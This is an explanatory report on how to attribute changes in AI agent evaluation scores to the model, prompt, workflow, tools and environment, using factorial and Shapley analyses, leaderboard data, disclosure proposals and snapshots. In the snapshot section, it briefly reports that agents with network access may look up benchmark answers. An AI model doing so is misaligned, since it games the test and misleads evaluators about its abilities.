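# Attributing changes in AI agent evaluations when the model, prompt, workflow and tools change together

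## What an agent is made of and what its score measures

An AI agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for example by searching files, running commands, reading the results and trying again. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt, and usually publish a single score for each agent, the share of tasks it solved. When a new version scores higher than the old one, readers often can't tell from the two scores what caused the gain, because the developer changed the model, its instructions and its tools in the same update. Attribution means finding out how much of the difference each change caused.

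The software around the model is the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) counts everything except the model as part of the harness: the system prompt, the tools, the way tool output returns to the model, and the trimming of overlong conversations. An agent benchmark tests the harness and the model working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

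Telling changes apart requires dividing the agent more finely, into four components. The model weights are the numbers that training produced. The prompt is the standing instructions that go to the model on every task, and the tools are the commands or functions it can call. The workflow is the control logic that sets the order of model calls, retries, context trimming, delegation and stopping. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division. It represents an agent as model parameters and a scaffold, and splits the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Memory is not a separate component here, so the rules for keeping and dropping text count as workflow.

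The boundaries between model, prompt, workflow and tools are partly convention. A tool's description is part of the text the model receives, so it could be counted as part of the prompt or as part of the tool. This report counts it as part of the tool, because a model can hardly use a tool without its description. For attribution, the evaluator needs to settle such cases before making any comparisons.

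### One repair task, step by step

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent to repair bugs in software repositories. It is old by the standards of the field, but its loop is easy to follow, and current coding agents still run a similar one. One example in their paper, *SWE-agent*, is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. SymPy's equation solver classified certain equations as sums of equal powers without checking that the powers were equal.

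The harness first assembles a text for the model from general instructions, documentation of the available commands, an optional worked demonstration, and the bug report. The instructions and demonstration are the prompt component, while the bug report is part of the task.

SWE-agent then calls the model, which returns a short piece of reasoning and one command. At this step the weights affect the reply, as do sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. If the reply is malformed, SWE-agent follows a retry rule, which is part of the workflow, and returns an error message and asks again until it gets a valid reply.

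The command is a tool call. In the SymPy example, the model had opened a 3,093-line file in SWE-agent's viewer, which displays at most 100 lines at a time. It then replaced lines 404 to 407 with a version containing the missing check. The edit command runs a linter, a program that looks for syntax errors, and discards any edit that fails. An agent with a plain editor could have saved a broken file and carried on, so the tools can change the outcome even when the model writes the same edit.

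The harness appends the result to the history and calls the model again with the longer text. After enough rounds, the harness has to shorten the history. SWE-agent collapses each tool result older than the last five into a single line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, waits until the conversation passes a token threshold and then replaces it with a shorter list of items. Both rules are part of the workflow, and they determine what information the model still has when it makes decisions late in a run.

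When an agent stops depends on both the model's weights and the workflow. The model produces the signal that the work is finished, and the workflow defines what counts as that signal. Codex ends its turn when the model replies without requesting a tool. mini-SWE-agent, a pared-down relative of SWE-agent, looks for a fixed marker at the start of a command's output (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). A spending cap can also end a run. Once a SWE-agent run had cost more than $4, the harness submitted whatever edits existed.

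Grading happens outside the agent. The benchmark's software applies the submitted change to the repository and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) formalizes this loop. The current state s consists of the history, files, plan, environment and remaining budget. One harness procedure, C, builds the context c = C(s). The model m then draws an action a from its response distribution π(a | c). A second procedure, U, executes the action and returns an observation and the next state, and a third, T, checks whether to stop. The model only chooses the action, but it does so at every turn, using context that the harness built from the model's earlier actions. This is why one cannot determine the model's share of the result from a transcript.

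### The benchmarks that recur

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on attribution.

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, which human annotators screened for clarity and fair tests. Anthropic puts the progress of language models on it at 40% to over 80% within one year.
- Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs in a command-line environment, such as building a Linux kernel from source. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.
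- tau-bench places the agent in customer service for a shop or an airline, with a second language model playing the customer.
- AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as email, shopping and payments, which the agent operates by writing code.
- ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere.
- GAIA asks questions that call for web search, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with one short answer that a program can check.

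### The score as a function of four components

Take a set of N tasks and hold the testing conditions still. For an agent with model m, prompt p, workflow w and tools t, let q_i(m, p, w, t) be its expected grade on task i, which for a pass-or-fail task is the probability of passing. The expected score is the average over tasks:

Y(m, p, w, t) = (1/N) · [q_1(m, p, w, t) + … + q_N(m, p, w, t)]

One exact version of every component, with settings such as temperature and time limit written down and the task set fixed, is a configuration. The causal effect of replacing model m with model m′ is the difference between two expected scores that share their other arguments:

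Y(m′, p, w, t) − Y(m, p, w, t)

The effects of a new prompt, workflow or tool set are defined in the same way. Each is the effect of one particular replacement, so there is no general "effect of the model". Each effect is also specific to the components that stayed in place, which are p, w and t when the model changes, and may differ with other components. The next section discusses this interaction. Estimating the model's effect requires running the new model in the old harness, a combination that the developer may never have shipped.

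Yang and colleagues tested enough variants of SWE-agent to roughly estimate each component's effect on the score. Their reference configuration, which used GPT-4 Turbo, solved 54 (18.0%) of the 300 tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench.

| Component | Replacement | Score | Difference from 18.0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | −5.0 points |
| Prompt | no worked demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 points |
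| Workflow | full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% | −3.0 points |
| Tools | no special edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 points |

In the same experiments, GPT-4 Turbo with only an ordinary Linux shell solved 11.0% of the tasks, 7 percentage points fewer than with SWE-agent. This is a real difference between the two harnesses, but it is not the effect of any one component, because the commands, their documentation and the handling of history all differ.

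### Chance and testing conditions

Nobody observes Y directly. Usually the agent attempts each task once and passes or fails, and the published score is the mean of those outcomes. That score is a random draw from a distribution whose mean is Y. Part of the randomness comes from sampling, since the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly by chance. Even at temperature zero, runs still differ in practice because rounding and the batching of requests on the server vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the small difference grows into a different strategy.

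In ten runs of each of twelve configurations on SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The 1.7-point difference for SWE-agent's demonstration, which amounts to five tasks, is smaller than any of these gaps and could easily be run-to-run variation.

The score also depends on things outside the four components, such as the computing resources available to the agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) varied only the resources of the containers in which the agent worked, keeping the model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks the same. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Part of the gain came from infrastructure errors, which fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. But above about three times the recommended resources, the agent also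 began to succeed with approaches that tight limits rule out, such as installing large software packages, so the limit had changed what the test measured. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Changes outside the agent can also affect its score. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing benchmark on which a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible by the time other researchers re-evaluated it. It also notes that one provider's safety filter may reject a prompt that another's allows, and the rejection then looks like incompetence. In tau-bench, a language model simulates the customer, so a new version of that model changes the test.

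Graders can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a task as written after finding a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can also affect the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

An agent also has a budget of money, time or tokens. Evaluators can usually set a deadline, but they do not always control how much the model reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, notes that some agents on Terminal-Bench fix or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an outside evaluator cannot see or correct.

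Y(m, p, w, t) is therefore shorthand, with a definite value only once the evaluator has fixed the environment, simulated user, grader and budget. When Wang and colleagues compare harnesses, they hold the tasks, environments, model checkpoint, serving software, context window, deadline and set of random seeds constant. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules and sampling fields, because those are part of what they are comparing.

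### Why several components change at once

Someone choosing between two products can ignore most of this, because the joint score describes the whole product. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that people also read the score as a property of the model and as a measure of the field's progress. They argue that neither reading is well defined until someone separates the model from the harness. Separating them would be easy if developers changed one thing at a time, but developers rarely have reason to do so.

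Companies ship the model and harness together and often fit one to the other. Codex carries instructions written for specific models, as Bolin mentions, so an evaluator who switches the model and believes they have changed only m has also changed part of the prompt, p. Models may also be fitted to harnesses. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), developers reportedly optimize some models during training for use with a specific harness.

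Harnesses also change much faster than models. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source coding harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5, compared with 0.8 for VS Code, a widely used code editor. At Codex's rate, about 160 harness releases would come out between two evaluations three months apart. Some updates install automatically, so users may mistake the effect of a harness update for a change in the model.

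The benchmark may also have changed in the meantime. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, repaired others and set a uniform time limit of eight hours. Its maintainers now change the first digit of the version number when agents need to be rerun, and the second when regrading the old runs is enough.

Finally, some agents change themselves. Ren and colleagues survey systems that make lasting updates from experience, either by training their weights on data from their own runs or by rewriting their prompts, memory, tools and control code. A few do both, and a later section discusses them. Several components of such an agent can change together without a new release, so it may finish a long evaluation with a different configuration from the one it started with.

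## Why a joint change cannot be attributed to its parts

Suppose a developer replaces an agent's model weights, prompt, workflow and tools in one release, and the score rises. Each component has an old and a new version, so the developer could have built 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. The before-and-after comparison covers only the all-old and all-new configurations. Nobody has run the other 14, so their expected scores have not been estimated.

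The missing scores matter because the gain is a sum of many effects. Write v(S) for the expected score when the components in the set S are new and the rest are old, so that v(∅) is the score of the old agent. Changing component i alone has the effect v({i}) − v(∅), which is its main effect, and there are four of these. Two changes together may yield more or less than the sum of their main effects, and the surplus or shortfall is their interaction:

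m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

Four components form six pairs. They also form four triples, each of which may add something that its single changes and pairs do not account for, and there is one last term for all four together. For any set T of changed components, the general formula is

m(T) = Σ over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S)

where |T| is the number of components in T. That makes 4 main effects and 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 interactions, 15 effects in all, and the joint gain is exactly their sum. (Textbooks on experimental design usually average a main effect over the versions of the other components instead of measuring it from the old configuration. The count is 15 either way.)

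The developer therefore has one equation with 15 unknowns. Rerunning both agents, however many times, only measures the total gain more precisely. It doesn't add a second equation, so the developer learns nothing more about the parts of the gain.

If the changes do not interact, the 11 interaction terms vanish, but that still leaves one equation with four unknowns. Assuming also that no change does harm only limits each main effect to between zero and the whole gain.

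### Two components and four scores

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer changes only the model and the prompt, and the four possible agents have these expected scores, in percent:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 40 | 41 |
| New model | 38 | 52 |

Changing both the model and the prompt raises the score from 40 to 52, a joint gain of 12 points. A developer who switches the model first sees the score fall to 38 and then rise to 52, and credits the model with −2 and the prompt with +14. A developer who rewrites the prompt first sees 41 and then 52, and credits the prompt with +1 and the model with +11. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 12. They differ because the two changes interact, and the interaction is 52 − 38 − 41 + 40 = 13 points, more than the whole gain. Perhaps the new model follows long instructions that the old one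 mostly ignored, while the old prompt relied on behavior specific to the old model.

A newer model can score lower in an unchanged harness. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 1.2 points in one harness and 6.8 in another.

Someone who has only the before-and-after scores sees 40 and 52. Another invented agent could have the same two scores if the new model alone scored 51, the new prompt alone scored 41, and the two changes did not interact. The new model would then add 11 points under either prompt. The right advice about shipping the model by itself would be opposite for the two agents, but nobody could tell them apart from the scores of 40 and 52.

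An intermediate release shows the effect of each change for only one order of changes. If the developer also tested the new model with the old prompt, the recorded results are 40, 38 and 52. These give the model's effect under the old prompt (−2) and the prompt's effect under the new model (+14). The interaction remains unknown because the old model was not tested with the new prompt. Four components can be changed in 24 different orders, and each component has eight possible effects, one for every combination of old and new versions of the other three. A release history that changes one component at a time follows one of those orders and gives only one of the eight effects for each component.

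### Dividing the gain with the Shapley value

A common response to order dependence is to average over the orders. The rule comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. In the invented example the model's Shapley value is (−2 + 11)/2 = 4.5 points and the prompt's is (1 + 14)/2 = 7.5, which together make 12. For a set N of n components the formula is

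φ_i = Σ over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With four components, the effect of changing i first and the effect of changing it last each get a weight of 1/4, and the six effects of changing it second or third get 1/12 each.

A simpler way to calculate the same value is to add a component's main effect to an equal share of each interaction it belongs to. The model's value is −2 + 13/2, and the prompt's is 1 + 13/2.

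This calculation shows that the Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit. The 13 points appear only when the new model and the new prompt are both present, so no experiment could show that 6.5 of them came from the model. The equal split follows from requirements that Shapley thought a fair division should meet, such as giving two interchangeable players the same amount. Crediting the whole interaction to the change that shipped last would break one of those requirements, but it would not misstate any fact about the agent.

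It also makes a Shapley value a poor guide to which components to install or remove. The model's share is +4.5, yet installing the new model alone would lower the score by 2 points, and removing it from the finished agent would lower the score by 11. Both decisions depend on the scores in particular cells of the table.

In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) measured a full set of combinations, though they divided the agent differently. They studied search agents before and after reinforcement learning, which had changed only the weights, and split the model's output into four roles: reasoning, the decision to search or answer, the search query, and the final answer. They assigned each role to either the trained or the untrained model and tested all 16 possible assignments on the same 1,000 questions.

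For one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the share of exactly correct answers on a set of factual questions by 31.6 points. Using the trained model only for the reasoning added 0.1 points. Reasoning's Shapley value was nevertheless 10.3 points, because the Shapley method splits each interaction equally among the parts involved. These shares added 5.7 points from pair interactions, 3.8 from three-way interactions and 0.7 from the four-way interaction. The largest pair interaction, between reasoning and the decision to search, was +8.8 points. The 10.3 points are a correct share of the total gain under this method, but they greatly overstate what the trained reasoning would add by itself.

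The separate effects can also add up to more than the total gain. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, the four main effects add up to 34.6 points, but the total gain was only 19.5. All six pairwise interactions were negative, which Chandradevan and colleagues interpreted as overlap between the roles. A developer who tested each change alone and added up the results would have greatly overestimated the total gain.

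Even with all 16 scores, some terms cannot be distinguished from noise. Chandradevan and colleagues put the noise in a single score at about one point. If that is the standard deviation and the scores vary independently, a pair interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of two points, and the four-way term, which combines all 16, has one of four points. By this estimate, the +8.8 is well above the noise, but Llama's four-way term of +2.8 is not.

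Shapley values have been applied to agents since at least 2025, when *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* computed them for planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computed them for five parts of a harness from all 32 combinations, using a model with 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, tool use received +17.7 points and planning −2.9 (95% interval −5.5 to −0.3). Planning therefore did harm on average over the combinations, though it may have helped in some of them. Reflection received 0.4 points on HotpotQA but 6.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a part's share depends on the task set as well as the harness. The raw scores were more useful for choosing a configuration. On 100 GSM8K problems, the agent with all five parts solved 24%, while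 the agent with only tool use, reasoning and reflection solved 43%.

### Changes that always coincide, and causes behind both

People often call the attribution problem "confounding", but the word covers two obstacles that need different remedies.

Statisticians call two changes aliased when they always occur together in the data, as when every agent with the new model has the new prompt and every agent with the old model has the old prompt. The records then cover only two of the four combinations of model and prompt, and collecting more of the same records would not cover the other two. Separating the changes requires running a missing combination, such as the new model with the old prompt.

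The other obstacle is a common cause, something that affects both the choice of components and the score. Team effort is an obvious candidate. A team with time and money is more likely to build an elaborate harness, and also more likely to read failed runs, fix the setup and submit only its best attempt. Its high score then comes partly from the harness and partly from this other work, but the leaderboard records only the harness.

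Even when every cell of the table is filled, a common cause can still produce the differences between harnesses. Suppose harnesses A and B are equally good, and careful preparation adds 10 points (again an invented number). If careful teams happened to choose A and hurried teams chose B, A would lead by 10 points with every model, and the complete table would look like strong evidence for A. The remedy is for one evaluator to run all the combinations with the same preparation, so that effort no longer varies with the harness.

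*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 126 pairings of a harness with a model. The runs cover only 74 of the 792 possible combinations of harness and model family, and 36 of the 44 harnesses appear with a single family. For those 36, the data cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model family. The combinations that do appear are also not a fair sample, because developers submit the pairings they think best to public leaderboards.

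### What leaderboard entries can show

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tried to work out how much of the difference between SWE-bench Verified scores is associated with the model and how much with the harness. They used the 134 entries on the leaderboard as of July 30, 2026, rather than running agents themselves. Only 61 entries had a single usable model tag. The tags were inconsistent, so they normalized the model names by hand and inferred each harness from the submission name. The resulting data covered 34 harnesses and 30 models, with entries for 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings. They computed the spread between the best and worst score in each group.

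| What the entries share | What differs | Median spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Harness | 15.6 points |
| Harness | Model | 12.0 points |
| Model and harness | Submission date | 5.4 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest spread of any single model. It appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard span only 8.8 points. This is good evidence that a leaderboard score depends on more than the model.

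The three medians are weaker evidence about how much the harness matters, because they are not quite comparable. The spread between best and worst tends to grow with the number of entries, even when the entries differ only by chance. On average, nine draws from the same bell curve span about 2.6 times as much as two draws do. A model with nine harnesses would therefore tend to show a larger spread than a pairing with two or three repeat submissions, even if the harness made no difference.

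The 5.4 points do not measure pure chance, either. They come from only five pairings, whose spreads were 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. The largest spread is from the epam-ai-run harness, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in three submissions labelled with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harness changed between submissions, which would make these entries another case of undisclosed changes.

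They also fitted an additive model, in which each score is the sum of a constant, a harness effect and a model effect. The fit used the 20 pairings that were sufficiently linked to one another, covering 10 harnesses and 7 models. The fitted values accounted for 98.9% of the variation in scores (R-squared = 0.989).

The R-squared of 0.989 overstates the support for separate, additive effects, because the fit estimates one constant, nine harness differences and six model differences from only 20 scores. These 16 parameters leave 4 degrees of freedom. Fitting pure noise this way would give an average R-squared of 15/19, or about 0.79. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowers 0.989 to about 0.95. The harness and model labels evidently carry some information, as expected on a leaderboard with models from several generations. But the scores provide little evidence on whether the effects are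 additive. A complete table of 10 harnesses and 7 models would have 70 cells and 9 × 6 = 54 independent interactions to check, while these 20 cells allow only 4.

An R-squared from a sparse table means little until it is compared with the R-squared that random labels produce. Ma and colleagues made this comparison. They used a regression to test how well harness identity explains why the link between a behavior, such as run length, and success differs between agents. They then shuffled the harness labels at random and refitted the regression. The shuffled labels still produced a mean R-squared of 0.33, and one shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.45. The real labels produced a higher R-squared than this chance baseline for only 7 of the 13 behaviors they studied.

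The leaderboard that produced the high R-squared also shows evidence of interaction between harness and model. Liu and colleagues looked for cases where two harnesses had both run with the same two models, then compared one harness's lead over the other under each model. In six of nine such comparisons, the lead differed by a statistically significant amount between the models after correction for multiple testing. In one of them, epam-ai-run and Agentless (a harness with a fixed sequence of steps) switched order between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the lead changed by 15.1 points.

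These tests resample the 500 tasks but treat each submitted score as fixed, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. In the comparison of epam-ai-run with SWE-agent, even the sign of the interaction depends on which epam-ai-run submission one counts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, epam-ai-run led by 95 tasks, averaged over its three submissions. With Claude 4 Sonnet it led by 51, which gives an interaction of +44. Using only the best of the three submissions would make the first lead 146 tasks and the interaction +95, while using only the worst would make them 30 and −21.

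Liu and colleagues describe their harness effects as observational and say that these effects also reflect engineering effort, unequal access to models, and how harness and model were fitted to each other. In their view, isolating the harness's own contribution would require running the same harnesses with the same models under controlled conditions.

### Disclosure and standard harnesses

Two groups of researchers have argued for changes in how the field reports agent scores. Zhang and colleagues want every submission to include a "harness card" describing the execution environment, tools, context handling, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. Someone comparing two cards could at least see what differed. For comparisons between models, they accept either running every model in one specified harness or deliberately varying the harness and reporting how the results change.

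Others have proposed similar disclosures. Liu and colleagues ask for a machine-readable record of the model, harness and version, which would have saved them from doing the work by hand. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends that an evaluation of a harness component state what support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it consumes. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* provides a reporting template that separates the model, the scaffold and the "world" of tools and information available to the agent. It applies the template to public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and finds that they omit information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings.

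Disclosure reduces the number of unknowns when it shows that some components did not change. If k components changed, there are 2^k − 1 unknown effects, so a card showing that only two of the four changed cuts the number from 15 to 3. Disclosing what changed cannot supply the missing scores, however. If the developer in the invented example published both prompts in full, readers would still have only two scores, 40 and 52.

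Zhu and colleagues argue that comparisons between models require a standard harness and a standard environment. They liken this to a wind tunnel, which holds air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that engineers can compare two wing shapes. The requirement would apply only to controlled comparisons of models, so product developers could still build whatever harness they like. The standard would have numbered versions, and evaluators would directly compare scores only within the same version.

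The main objection is that a standard harness may suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that any harness contains design choices that interact with models' properties. For example, a harness that makes the model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. In the invented example, a benchmark standardized on the old prompt would score the new model 2 points below the old one, while a benchmark standardized on the new prompt would score it 11 points above, even though both comparisons would be properly controlled.

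Zhu and colleagues reject commercial agents as a testbed because, they say, running a competitor's model in Claude Code measures how well it tolerates a harness built for someone else's model. They recommend smolagents, an open-source library, as a neutral harness. That removes the advantage a vendor's model has in its own harness, but smolagents still gives the model about 2,000 words of instructions, including an explicit planning procedure, and there's no reason to expect all models to benefit equally from them.

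An interaction between model and harness is more likely to change the ranking when the models' scores are close. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the standard harness. With gaps this small, a moderate interaction is enough to reorder the models. A standard harness is still useful because its results can show which model scores higher in that harness, but it is a mistake to report them without that qualification.

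Comparing models on a standard harness also requires keeping the harness version fixed. Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and many entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard use it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of automated graders, lists 20 pairs of successive entries with scores on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Twelve pairs are labelled as model upgrades, but in 11 of them the mini-SWE-agent version also changed. For instance, the score rose by 18.4 points between GLM 4.6 and GLM 5, while mini-SWE-agent changed from version 1.17.1 to 2.0.0. Only the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 kept the same version, and its score rose by 0.8 points.

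Two other pairs in Li's list suggest the effect of a new version alone. GPT-5.2 gained 4.4 points when mini-SWE-agent moved from version 1.17.2 to 2.0.0, and GPT-5 mini lost 6.0 points in the move from 1.7.0 to 2.0.0. Each figure compares just two submissions, and the GPT-5 mini entries may also differ in reasoning effort, which only the older one specifies. Ten runs of one unchanged configuration can differ by as much as 6 points, so chance could explain either result. These pairs therefore don't justify subtracting a fixed "version effect" from the score changes in the 11 upgrades.

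Ma and colleagues had the same problem with their own mini-SWE-agent data, which ranged from version 0.0.0 to 1.17.2. They warn that some differences they attribute to models may reflect harness improvements that arrived with newer models. They therefore limited their main baseline to the nine models run on version 1.0.0.

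## Snapshots that hold the unchanged parts still

To measure what a new model adds, an evaluator has to run it in the exact harness that produced the old score. In Li's list of mini-SWE-agent results, the harness version changed in 11 of the 12 model upgrades. A snapshot, which is a stored version that can be restored later, lets the evaluator keep the harness fixed. Storing one doesn't estimate the model's effect, because someone still has to run the missing combinations of model and harness.

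A configuration snapshot holds the agent and its settings. An environment snapshot holds what the agent acts on at the start of a task, such as files, databases and web pages. A mid-run snapshot holds one moment of a run in progress, including the conversation so far and everything the agent has changed. Comparing average scores requires configuration and environment snapshots. Mid-run snapshots are much harder to get right and serve narrower questions, such as whether a failing run would have succeeded if another model had taken over at step 20 (a later section covers such forks).

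### What to pin

| Part | What to store |
| --- | --- |
| Model | dated version and provider, or the weights file; inference software, numerical precision, sampling settings, reasoning effort |
| Prompt | the full text as sent to the model, with its hash |
| Tools | code, names, descriptions, parameter schemas, and the parser that reads the model's tool calls |
| Workflow | the exact code version, with its rules for retries, trimming and stopping |
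| Container | the image, plus limits on processor, memory, time and network access |
| Web content | the pages and the search index, including how it ranks results |
| Simulated user | model version, prompt and settings |
| Grader | test code, or the judging model's version and prompt |
| Tasks | the list of tasks that actually ran |
| Randomness | seeds and, for a mid-run snapshot, the position in each random stream |

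A hash is a short code computed from a text, and practically any edit to the text changes the hash. Comparing hashes shows whether two prompts are identical. Nobody can rebuild a prompt from its hash, though, so the evaluator needs to keep the text too.

A dated model name does not fix how the model runs. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same weights can behave differently under vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face Transformers, three programs for running models. The parser can also change the result. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict parser records a failure, while a lenient one lets the call run.

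Nor does fixing the model help when the harness updates itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes outside the model:

- From March 4 to April 7, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.
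- From April 16 to April 20, the system prompt contained a new limit on the length of replies.

The API, through which developers call the model directly, was unaffected, so an evaluator using it would have found no decline. Claude Code users, however, could reasonably have concluded that the model had become worse. Each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad decline.

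Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug was especially hard to find because an unrelated internal experiment interfered, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company was in effect testing a different configuration from the one its customers had. It now plans to have more staff use the exact public build.

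Network access belongs on the list because an agent may be able to look up the answer. Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor, tested this on SWE-bench Pro by sealing the repositories' version history and restricting internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The restrictions also widened the gap between the two models from 12.4 to 19.0 points. Cursor imposed both restrictions together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

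Even the task list can change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the set, so a model's score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of them it would have solved.

### Replacing the live web with stored pages

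*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models, is the most extensive attempt to fix both harness and environment. (Zhu also led the position paper on standard harnesses.) It describes every benchmark by its instructions, tools and environment, and runs them all in one shared harness based on smolagents. Each task gets its own copy of the files and databases, so one run cannot alter another's starting point. The framework keeps the original success criteria. For tasks that need the web, an offline mode replaces live access with stored pages.

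The team moved seven benchmarks into the framework and ran 15 models more than 400,000 times. They compared three conditions on two sets of tasks that depend on retrieval: the web-search part of BFCL, a benchmark for tool calling, and the research part of MultiAgentBench, in which several agents work together. The scores are percentages.

| Tasks and model | Original harness, live web | Shared harness, live web | Shared harness, stored pages |
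| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

On the live web, switching to the shared harness changed the four scores by +2.0, +12.0, −54.5 and −53.5 points. Within the shared harness, switching from the live web to stored pages added 34.5, 7.5, 7.0 and 37.7 points.

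An unreliable web accounts for some, but not all, of the second set of differences. For example, one BFCL question asks for the current headmaster of a particular English school. The school's website refused the agent's requests, and the agent ran out of steps. With the stored pages, the same model in the same harness found the name.

But Zhu and colleagues warn that the gaps do not isolate the effect of the web's instability, because the stored version also changed what information the agent could find and how that information was presented. For BFCL, they collected the benchmark's official reference pages, added pages from a simulated search and some irrelevant snippets, and had a language model summarize the text. One stored record about a billionaire's wealth is 176 characters long, while a live Wikipedia page for the same question was roughly 13,000 characters long and started with menus.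 Qwen3's average input fell from 126,900 tokens per task on the live web to 16,900 with the stored version. The offline agent therefore had an easier job, because it searched a small collection built around the right answers.

A stored collection can also settle an ambiguity in the question. Another BFCL task asks about the mayor of the fighter Jon Jones's hometown, and the expected answer assumes the hometown is Rochester. The agent with stored pages went straight to Rochester's mayor. The live search ranked Endicott, New York, first, so the agent using it looked for the wrong mayor's wife and lost the point.

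In the harness comparison, the scores for the original harness are the benchmarks' published ones, so the web may have changed before the new runs. The grader can also differ, because UniACE uses Gemini 3 Flash where a language model does the grading, and that model came out after MultiAgentBench. These differences alone are unlikely to explain a drop of more than 50 points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

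The design also lacks a fourth condition, the original harness with stored pages, which is needed to tell whether the harness effect would be the same offline. This is worth checking because the environment clearly affects the gap between models. In the same harness on MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini leads Llama by 4.3 points with the live web and by 35.0 points with stored pages.

UniACE does provide scores that another team could reproduce, with every model given the same harness and the same pages. The test is less realistic, though, because an agent that copes well with blocked pages and outdated search results gets no credit for it. Zhu and colleagues accept this loss of realism in their position paper, comparing a fixed environment to a written examination, which cannot cover everything a candidate will meet at work but is the same for every candidate.

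### Identical copies that differ from the original run

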